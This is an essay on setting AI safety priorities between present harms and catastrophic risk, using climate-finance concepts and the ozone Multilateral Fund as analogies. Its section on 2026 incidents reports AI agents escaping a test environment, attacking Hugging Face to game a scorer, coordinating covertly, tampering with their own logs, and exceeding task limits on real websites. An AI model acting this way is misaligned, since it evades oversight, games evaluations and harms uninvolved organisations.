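# Present AI harms and long-term catastrophic risk: setting priorities in the light of the climate negotiations

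## The dispute over AI priorities and its climate parallel

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to prevent damage from AI systems, whether caused by bad design, misuse or loss of human control. Governments, researchers and funders disagree over how much of that effort should go to harms happening now and how much to preventing a future catastrophe. The disagreement is partly regional. Rich countries led most of the early international meetings on AI. Advocates for the Global South (developing countries as a group, sometimes called the "Global Majority") often ask for help with problems those countries already have.

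States in the UN climate talks have argued since 1991 over a similar question, whether to pay first for preventing future warming or for the damage already under way. The climate talks have a record of thirty-five years of alliances, promises and payments, while AI negotiations go back only a few years. The parallel is partial, but the climate record shows what states did when they had to choose.

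### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as fraud, discrimination, unsafe performance in poorly served languages, surveillance and job loss. In one of the best-known cases, the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to look for fraud, wrongly accused families based on them and demanded large repayments. This pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, according to the AI researchers Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

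Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent collapse. For example, a chatbot could guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon. Ashby notes in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and researchers at the think tank RAND have raised this worry.

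The Dutch families can testify, sue and vote, but an AI-assisted epidemic has no victims yet and may never have any, so the case for preventing one rests on estimates. Weighing a known loss against a small chance of an enormous one is hard, and economists' tools for it (discounting, expected loss) do not settle the question.

### The quarrel of 2023

People who study AI had disagreed for years, mostly among themselves, about whether to put present harms or long-term risks first. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that called for a temporary halt to AI development. Weeks later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, began to warn the public about where his field was heading. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to "sci-fi" "dressed up as science" and asked for attention to present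 problems that experts had been warning about for many years.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, but Meta's leaders did not. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) highlights AI-made bioweapons from a list of routes to disaster that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, sent to reporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls it crucial to deal with the harms people already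 feel, but the signed statement does not mention them.

Most of the criticism was about that omission. In June, *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the conversation. The editorial ends by calling such stories "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July in *Nature and the Machines*, counting the journal among the critics who would set the question of extinction aside or put it off into the distant future.

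The charge of distraction predates the statement, and its earlier form had more to do with geography. Singh and Vale argued in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that researchers in rich countries set the agenda and so decide which problems get the limited funding. They pointed to armed drones that rich countries' forces use in the Middle East and Africa, call centres in places like the Philippines, where chatbots may replace the staff, and the electronic waste that poorer countries take in. They consider these dangers equal to superintelligence in size and moral weight, but their examples don't establish this, because they neither total the damage nor compare it with an estimate of the risk from superintelligence. Their point about who sets the agenda doesn't depend on the two being equal.

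Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, replied to its critics in August. They answered the suspicion that it was an industry ploy by pointing out that most signers were academics with no job in industry. They rejected the charge that it distracted from present harms, calling the choice between present harms and catastrophic risk a "false dichotomy" because both have the same roots. One root is technical, since nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Their example is a health-care program that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the program discriminated against them. They argue that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do irreversible damage. The other root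 is commercial, since companies and agencies gain by deploying AI quickly and seldom answer for the results. They think this explains both Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten users, and the Dutch tax authority's decision to replace human judgment.

They proposed four remedies:

- public oversight of the computing power and data that go into AI
- independent audits of AI developers
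- human control over critical decisions
- more money for safety and for the study of social effects

This answer is fair for rules, since an auditor who can inspect a company's models can look for both bias and dangerous capabilities. It works less well for money, because none of the four remedies pays anything to a family that an algorithm has already ruined, and Brauner and Chan grant that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. In 2023, neither side had evidence on whether talk of catastrophe reduces what present harms receive, an effect known as crowding out.

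### Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage

Climate negotiators have separate names for kinds of spending that people arguing over AI priorities treat as one. The states in the UN climate convention meet at a yearly conference, the COP, which decides by consensus. The meetings run from COP1 in 1995 to COP31, in Antalya in November 2026. Much of what the states dispute falls under three headings.

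Mitigation means cutting emissions to prevent future warming, for instance by closing a coal plant. The whole world benefits, whoever pays, and most of the benefit comes decades later. The AI counterpart is preventing catastrophe, which includes testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous abilities, keeping models off the internet during testing, and withholding any that fail.

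Adaptation means adjusting to warming so that it does less harm, for example by building a sea wall or planting seed that survives drought. Most of the benefit stays in the place where the money is spent. The equivalent for AI is strengthening societies against it. For example, a hospital can repair its software before an AI-assisted attacker finds the flaw, and a ministry can hire people able to check a welfare algorithm. Poorer countries usually ask for this as capacity-building, which means giving countries the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern a technology.

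"Loss and damage" refers to the harm that mitigation and adaptation have failed to prevent, and to the question of who pays for it. An island that has lost farmland to the sea needs money, because cutting emissions will not bring the land back. The AI counterpart is compensating people AI has harmed, such as the Dutch families or a call-centre worker who has lost their job to a chatbot in another country.

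The climate parallel fits AI only roughly. Present harms don't all belong under one heading, because the cheapest way to deal with a biased algorithm is often to stop using it, which resembles mitigation more than adaptation. Some adaptation also guards against catastrophe. Good disease surveillance, for example, makes a country safer from engineered viruses as well as natural ones. And all three kinds of climate spending deal with the effects of one physical cause, greenhouse gases, while AI does harm in many unrelated ways. So cutting emissions reliably reduces later spending on damage, but nobody can promise that work on catastrophic AI risk will do the same.

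The division is still useful because each heading has its own supporters. Countries that have emitted little but suffer much from climate change tend to press for adaptation and for loss and damage. Most developing countries negotiate together as the G77 and China. The small island states in that bloc, which are at high risk from rising seas and storms, also have their own group, the Alliance of Small Island States. These countries appeal to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that all states share a duty to act, but those with more responsibility and means must do more. There is no agreed equivalent for AI.

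### Why anyone has to choose

Ashby, like Brauner and Chan, thinks governments should deal with both kinds of AI risk, and she rejects limited resources as a reason to drop either. Few people on either side would disagree. But a government that deals with both still has to decide how much effort to put into each, and at least four of the things it needs are in short supply.

Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk compete most obviously for public money. A grant to test frontier models for bioweapon skills, for example, cannot also pay for checking how medical chatbots perform in Hausa. Expert staff may be scarcer still, since few people can analyse a frontier model in depth and AI companies employ many of them. Even the companies run short of staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved teams from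 their usual work to security and let each team return only after it had met set criteria.

Present AI harms and long-term risks compete more directly for negotiating time and political attention than for money, because budgets can grow if voters agree, while time and attention can hardly grow at all. A COP lasts about two weeks, and under consensus a state can hold up an item it dislikes until it gets movement on one it cares about. Small delegations feel this most because they cannot staff several rooms at once. The same foreign ministries face the same limit in AI talks. *Nature*'s editors were worried about political attention. A prime minister who gives one speech on AI in a year will build it around one theme.

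### The incidents of 2026

An AI system escaping its controls was still hypothetical when the signers and their critics argued in 2023, but in July 2026 it happened on a large scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems and had loosened their usual refusals for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access, but they found and exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with program packages. They then moved through the company's research network to a machine that was online and from there broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

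OpenAI's agents (copies of its models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, found this in the records, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had first said that the models wanted the answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce any answer and wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers as honest work. About 1,200 agents had turned a file-sharing system into a message board and posted 70,000 messages there, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face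 had made the break-in public.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the model went beyond the bounds of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

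These were hacking exercises, and a sceptic can fairly say that people who remove a model's safeguards and tell it to hack should not be surprised when it does. That objection is harder to make about the milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.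 The police learned of this from Anthropic in October. Their site had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator had received it. Anthropic calls the common pattern "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

The damage was small, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its own report as minimal. These are present harms, minor compared with the Dutch affair, but they are also the kind of behavior that has always worried people about catastrophic risk, with systems gaining access nobody gave them, working together and hiding what they are doing. They also lend some support to Brauner and Chan's claim of a common root. The health-care program targeted spending instead of need, and OpenAI's agents pursued a score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure. The remedies still differ, since hospitals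 can replace a bad measure of need, while OpenAI had to rebuild the isolation and monitoring of its research systems.

Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to take part in anyone's test, yet both had to deal with the results. Small island states have made much the same complaint about other countries' emissions since 1991. Two things mostly determined what became of that complaint and of the rival demand to put prevention first, and both are worth looking for in each of the climate, ozone and AI cases. The first is who allied with whom, especially whether rich and developing countries formed a cross-bloc coalition, one that cuts across the usual negotiating blocs. The second is which governments or companies promised money, for which kind of harm, and how much of it arrived.

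## Ways of weighing present harm against future catastrophe

Economists and philosophers have several methods for comparing a loss today with a possible loss later, and governments have tried most of them on climate change. Each method depends on at least one number or judgment that reasonable people dispute. Identifying it helps explain disagreements about AI spending, which may come from different views about a probability or about whose losses matter most.

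### Discounting

A person who can earn 3% interest needs only £100 today to have £103 next year. For that reason economists treat £103 next year as worth £100 now, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains. The same rule covers a future loss: divide it by (1 + r) once for every year until it happens, where r is the discount rate. Markets set the rate on a loan. For public decisions whose effects outlast the people making them, economists often calculate it with a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

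r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for a person with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The two reasons to discount are therefore impatience and the expectation that later people will be richer.

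In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. He set δ, the annual discount on future welfare itself, at 0.1%, to cover only the chance that humanity dies out for an unrelated reason. He set η, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, at 1. With growth of 1.3% a year, his discount rate came to about 1.4%, and he called for deep cuts in emissions at once. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist with his own climate model, used about 5.5% and favoured modest cuts that tighten over time. He put δ at 1.5%, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The remaining four percentage points reflect the expectation that later people will be richer.

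That gap of four points has a large effect over a century. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's, so Stern would pay more than fifty times as much to prevent it.

Ramsey himself thought it ethically indefensible to care less about people because they live later, and many philosophers and economists agree. With δ at 1.5%, the welfare of someone living fifty years from now counts for about half as much as ours. Nordhaus starts from what investors actually earn. At 3% a year, $10 trillion grows to more than $190 trillion in a century, which would more than cover climate damage of $100 trillion. People alive then would be better off if we invested the money than if we spent it on cutting emissions. At 2% it grows to only about $70 trillion, and cutting emissions is the better choice. This argument is weak because no investment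 reliably carries money across centuries to the people who will need it. Interest rates also mostly reflect how richer people now alive plan their own lives, since poor people save little.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, ran his model three times to find the source of his disagreement with Stern. In each run he calculated the best carbon price, the tax at which cutting one more ton of emissions costs as much as the damage it avoids. With his usual settings, the price in 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon. When he lowered δ to 0.1% and left η at 1, it rose to $159. When he kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched real interest rates and savings, it fell to about $20. One can therefore agree with Stern that later generations matter as much as ours (a δ near zero) and still reject his conclusion, by holding that an extra dollar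 does much less for people who are already rich (a high η).

The dispute remains unresolved. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low discount rate but argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they tend to suppose. In the United States, the official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under the Obama administration, $7 or less under the first Trump administration, and $190 under the Biden administration. Much of the difference came from the discount rate. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop considering the figure.

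The choice of discount rate matters much less for AI if the catastrophe is only years away. A loss of $1 million in ten years is worth about $870,000 today at Stern's rate and about $585,000 at Nordhaus's. The larger figure is only one and a half times the smaller, while two careful people can easily differ by a factor of a hundred over the chance of an AI catastrophe. The main disagreements are then about how likely the catastrophe is, how much a given effort would reduce the risk (its tractability) and who would bear the loss.

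The discount rate matters again for extinction, which would prevent every later generation. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices, count the loss of those generations as most of the harm. Welfare a thousand years away keeps 37% of its weight if δ is 0.1%, but only about one three-millionth if δ is 1.5%. A government that cares only about people now alive and their children can ignore this part of the argument and may still have enough reason to worry about AI.

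### Expected loss and very bad outcomes

The usual way to handle uncertainty is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. A certain loss of $10 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion both have an expected loss of $10 billion. To decide where to spend, a government also needs to know how far its money would reduce each expected loss.

In an invented example, two programmes cost $10 million each. One checks welfare algorithms and prevents $30 million of wrongful demands on families. The other tests frontier AI and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, an expected benefit of $100 million, so it looks better. But if it lowers the chance only to 0.999%, the expected benefit is $10 million and the algorithm checks look better. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so the ranking depends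 on a guess.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that when nobody knows the basic structure of a system such as the climate, very bad outcomes remain more likely than standard statistical methods would imply. Statisticians say that such a distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail". New evidence helps, but it cannot rule out the extremes.

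The expected loss from a catastrophe depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they become more damaging. Suppose each step toward the worst case is ten times as damaging as the one before. If each step is also a hundred times less likely, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Under conditions like these, the expected loss is unlimited and comparing costs with benefits no longer gives a usable answer, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem".

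Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and how strongly society dislikes risk. In the series above, changing a single number from 5 to 100 removes the problem, and the available evidence may not be enough to determine which number is right. Weitzman's argument is a reason to find out how bad the worst cases could be before relying on an average, but a finance ministry cannot use it to work out how much to spend.

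The main objection to reasoning from expected losses is that tiny probabilities with no evidence behind them can dominate every choice. Nordhaus raised a version of it against Stern. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 on. Under Stern's assumptions, the world should be willing to pay about $7 trillion today to remove it, or about $1 trillion if there were only a 10% chance that the flaw existed. Nordhaus said this put present decisions on a "hair-trigger", and that countries reasoning the same way might start wars over "speculative futuristic technologies" three centuries ahead.

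His example depends on a very low discount rate, but the same thing happens without one whenever the imagined damage is large enough, so the money goes to whoever describes the worst disaster. The method can also support opposite policies. One person can imagine that a pause in AI development prevents extinction, and another that it delays the medicine that would have stopped a deadly plague.

The objection has force against someone who says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies almost any expense, but little against someone who puts the chance at 5%, which is not tiny. That person instead has to defend the estimate with evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face together, which is evidence that AI systems can take the early steps of a loss of control. It is much weaker evidence about whether the later steps would follow, and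 most of the disagreement between people who estimate 1% and people who estimate 20% is about those later steps.

### Who bears the loss

Adding up dollars treats $1,000 as the same loss to a banker and to a farmer. Weighting losses by η can correct this, because η measures how much more a dollar matters to someone with less. If η is 1, a dollar lost by a person on a quarter of the average income counts four times as much as one lost by a person on the average income. If η is 2, it counts sixteen times as much. Suppose the families in the example of the two programmes live on a quarter of the income of the average person whom the catastrophe would hurt. With η at 1, their $30 million counts as $120 million, and the algorithm checks do better than even the more successful version of the frontier tests.

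Nordhaus pointed out that, on Stern's own growth forecast, consumption per person would rise from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, and that severe climate damage would reduce the later figure only to about $81,000. It is fair to ask why people alive today should consume less for the sake of people so much richer. But the high η that makes this a persuasive argument against paying for the future also implies that rich people today should give far more to poor people today.

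Averages also don't show who pays and who gains. If Germany pays to cut emissions and the main beneficiaries are farmers in Bangladesh in 2080, those farmers may be no richer than the Germans who paid, so there may be little reason to discount their losses. Discounting for growth is based on the assumption that later people will be richer, but the survivors of a catastrophic collapse would be poorer.

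Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate in economics, drew a different conclusion from the gap between rich and poor. In an essay for the online economics library Econlib, he noted that people in developing countries depend on farming, and that climate affects diseases that already afflict hundreds of millions of them. He argued that rising incomes would make them less vulnerable to both dangers, so their "best defense against climate change" would be "their own continued development". In remarks reported by Newswise, he said that cutting childhood hunger over the next fifty years, for example, would greatly weaken the effect of climate change on health, because well-nourished people resist disease better.

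*Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development* (2011), a working paper that sets out to test Schelling's idea that development should come first, calls the idea controversial. The World Bank had responded to it in *Understanding the Links between Climate Change and Development*, a chapter of its 2010 development report. The chapter argues that unchecked warming threatens to reverse gains such as the escape of an estimated 400 million people from poverty between 1990 and 2005. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Schelling's case is strong for damage that depends on how poor people are, such as deaths from malaria. The World Bank's case is stronger where the climate itself prevents a country from getting richer, because development then cannot come first.

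For AI, Schelling's reasoning supports helping poorer countries build their own hospitals, courts and technical staff, since a country with competent auditors is harder to harm with a bad algorithm. The reasoning carries over less well in two respects. Development usually makes people less dependent on the weather but more dependent on computers, so a country that moves its banks and power grid online becomes easier to attack with AI. National development also cannot protect anyone from human extinction.

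### Dividing a budget

Even if everyone agreed on how much present harms and catastrophic risk matter, they could still disagree about how to divide the money. Suppose a government has 100 units to spend and gives preventing catastrophe three times the weight of reducing present harms. Suppose also that returns diminish in a particular way, with every doubling of the money for one cause adding the same amount of good. Mathematically, the good that x units do is proportional to the logarithm of x, and the government wants to make this as large as possible:

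3 ln(x) + ln(100 − x)

If x is the money for preventing catastrophe, the best division is where moving a unit either way would gain nothing, so 3/x = 1/(100 − x). That gives 75 units for preventing catastrophe and 25 for present harms.

Suppose instead that returns are constant, so that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first. Each unit then does three times as much good if spent on catastrophic risk, so all 100 should go there. That would be true even if the weights were 1.01 to 1, because with constant returns any difference in weight, however small, is enough to justify spending the whole budget on one side.

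The assumption about returns affects both whether to split the money and in what proportions, while the weights affect only the proportions. If the good that money does grows with its square root, so that returns diminish more slowly than under a logarithm, the same weights of 3 to 1 give a split of 90 to 10. Officials who all give catastrophe three times the weight could therefore recommend 75, 90 or 100 units for it, depending on whether they assume logarithmic, square-root or constant returns.

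AI safety funding can be expected to have diminishing returns, because the first grants in a neglected area usually pay for the most obvious work, such as testing a medical chatbot in a major language that nobody has tried. But some work achieves little until its funding passes a threshold. A system for monitoring frontier AI may do little good until it covers nearly all the companies that could build a dangerous model, so half the necessary money may buy much less than half the protection. In that case it can be better to fund one project fully than to split the money between two.

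Logarithmic returns also give a reason to compromise when people disagree about the weights. Suppose one minister wants to spend 75 of 100 units on catastrophe and another wants to spend 75 on present harms. If the government follows the wrong minister, it does only as much good as it could have done with about 58 units, divided in the best way. If it splits the money evenly, it does as much good as it could have done with about 88, whichever minister is right. The UN's Green Climate Fund also aims for a 50:50 split, between mitigation and adaptation.

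All these calculations treat the two causes as separate and the total budget as fixed. Warnings about catastrophe might increase the budget by making voters more willing to pay for AI safety in general, or they might draw support away from work on present harms. Researchers can test these effects by experiment. Whether the causes are separate depends partly on how catastrophes happen.

### Harms that add up

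Most writing on AI and extinction has imagined a single decisive event, in which one system far more intelligent than people escapes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gases, which are dangerous in total though each emission is minor.

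Kasirzadeh illustrates how smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, without replacing them. Fake images and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have taken over badly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets already made unstable by AI trading crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In the story, no single AI system sets out to destroy humanity, and none of the earlier problems would have been fatal alone.

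If this is right, some of the money spent on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk, and the two causes in the budget example overlap. Kasirzadeh wants research to give equal attention to the failures of superintelligent systems and to the ways social harms compound. She also wants an international body to control the most advanced AI development, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. Alongside it, many separate regulators would watch their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

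Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but the world economy recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. She accepts that the complexity is real but replies that ignoring it would be worse than building systems to watch for early signs of trouble. She leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie, and without them a regulator could not tell which disruptions should cause alarm.

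Her argument also gives more reason to address some present harms than others. She acknowledges that not all social risks could contribute to a catastrophe. Cyberattacks and mass disinformation could, because they damage systems that everything else relies on. The Dutch benefits scandal ruined families but did not threaten the country's survival. Someone who funds work on present harms only because they might add up to a catastrophe would have little reason to help those families.

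### Agreement without shared reasons

People who cannot settle these questions may still be able to agree on what to do. In an early paper on the divide, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) went further, proposing that the two sides work together without resolving their differences. It borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same rule for different reasons and leave the reasons aside. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement will not end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of the paper's examples.

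One area they suggest is the publication of AI research that others could misuse. A person worried about present harms might want researchers to be more careful because criminals could use the results against vulnerable people. Someone worried about catastrophe might want the same caution because it would make the open release of a very advanced system less likely. They also suggest limits on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and rules that stop authorities from secretly steering what citizens think.

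They support this with three cases from the history of other technologies. In 2003 a public quarrel between the prominent scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a crude picture of nanotechnology as a divided field. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on specific policy goals, won over officials and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hand-picked cases cannot prove that unity produces influence, since an easier problem could explain both.

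Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in their proposal. Because the parties never examine why they agree, the agreement may break down without warning when AI changes. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may produce only a vague principle, such as "responsible" AI development, which everyone can sign because it requires nothing. As a remedy, Stix and Maas suggest agreeing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

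Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, look for common ground in ordinary risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year while preparing for the day when its whole business becomes unsustainable, and competent managers do not treat these as rival concerns. Sætra and Danaher propose placing AI risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their illustration, human extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, and discrimination is almost certain but has a lower one. The response to each risk should be proportionate, and can include knowingly tolerating the risk.

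A grid is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, but it does not settle whether an unlikely disaster should come before a common injustice. The questions about probability, weights and returns remain. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to take part. Emily Bender, a linguist, has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, link longtermism to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Critics like these think that including extinction on the grid at all concedes too much.

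More recently, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, that they took both current and long-term risks seriously but thought extreme claims, whether hopeful or fearful, undermine effective governance. Accountability is a plausible subject for the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe because, like independent audits, it can serve both sides.

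Money is harder to agree on than rules, but a fixed split of funding between present harms and future catastrophe can still work as an incompletely theorized agreement, because the parties need not say which cause matters more. They do have to decide which projects count toward each half and who pays.

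## The ozone fund: paying developing countries to join a treaty

For the ozone layer, governments did agree on which projects count and who pays. In 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Three years later rich countries agreed to pay the extra costs developing countries would face in complying. The treaty now has 198 parties. They have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

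### A danger mostly in the future

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the standard coolant in refrigerators, and also in foam and spray cans. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift upward for years until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists began to warn about this in the early 1970s. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the expected effects of ozone loss included more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, and damage to farming and sea life.

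Some damage had begun by 1987. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier. But hardly anyone lives under that hole, skin cancer takes decades to develop, and one common CFC stays in the air for about a century. Most of the people the treaty would protect were children or not yet born, so paying for it resembled paying for climate mitigation.

The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons (chemicals in fire extinguishers), but it banned nothing outright. The text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also let producers exceed the limit by up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before making any cuts.

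India and China still stayed out of the treaty. Most of their households had no refrigerator, CFCs were the cheap way to provide one, and rich countries had released nearly all the CFCs already in the air. In 1989, at a conference of 124 nations in London, the two governments asked industrialised countries for a fund to pay for the switch to more expensive chemicals. They indicated that signing would be difficult without such changes, according to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education.

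Rich countries had good reason to listen. India and China had about 1.9 billion people between them, and outside the treaty they had no limit on CFC use. Even at the treaty's limit for developing countries during their ten-year wait, 0.3 kilograms per person a year, the two would have used 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the whole world used in 1986. That would have cancelled most of the benefit of the rich countries' cuts.

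### The London bargain of 1990

The parties met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the treaty, and 42 states that had not joined, including China and India, also sent delegations. The parties changed the goal from halving CFCs to eliminating them by 2000, and added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the list of controlled substances. That made membership more expensive for developing countries, so the terms for them became a central issue.

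Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, now measured against the stricter targets. They did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999 or end it until 2010. The delay gave them time to obtain funds and introduce alternatives, as edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains. It also let them wait while companies in rich countries developed substitutes and lowered their price.

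The parties also created the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance roughly in proportion to their UN dues. The treaty requires the fund to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying, as the two sides define them. Contributions must come on top of other aid. Under a new article of the treaty, developing countries' ability to comply would depend on rich countries providing the money and technology, so a developing country that got neither had an excuse for missing its targets.

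The remaining issue was who would control the money. At the World Bank, countries that contribute more capital have more votes, but the ozone fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/7* records that in 1994 the first group included the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the second included China, Algeria and Argentina. The chair alternates between the two groups.

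The committee looks for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of all votes cast and a majority within each group. If all seven donors and three of the seven recipients vote for a project, it has ten of the fourteen votes, more than two-thirds, but still fails because most recipients did not vote for it. Unlike at a COP, no single state can block a decision, but neither side can be outvoted as a group. The full meeting of the treaty's parties has the same rule for decisions about the fund. As of July 2026, the parties had never taken a formal vote on anything.

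Most of the argument in London was about how developing countries would get the new technology. Near the end China announced that it meant to join the treaty, and a day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to do the same. "Many of our concerns have now been met," she told the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). China joined in June 1991. That month the parties raised the fund's first three-year budget from $160 million to $200 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1991 vol 193 c518W*, 1991). India joined in 1992.

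### What counts as an incremental cost

A hypothetical refrigerator factory shows how the rule works. It makes 100,000 refrigerators a year with CFCs in the cooling circuit and insulating foam. The owner switches to a coolant and a foaming agent that are chlorine-free but flammable, so the factory needs new filling machines, gas detectors, ventilation and staff training, which cost $1.5 million. At the same time, the owner spends $1 million on a second production line.

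The fund would count the $1.5 million but not the second line, which the treaty did not make necessary. The new compressors cost $3 more per refrigerator and the new coolant saves $1, so each refrigerator costs $2 more to make. If the fund covers this for one year, it adds $200,000, for a total of $1.7 million. A foreign company owns 15% of the factory, and the fund does not pay that company's share, so the grant falls to $1,445,000.

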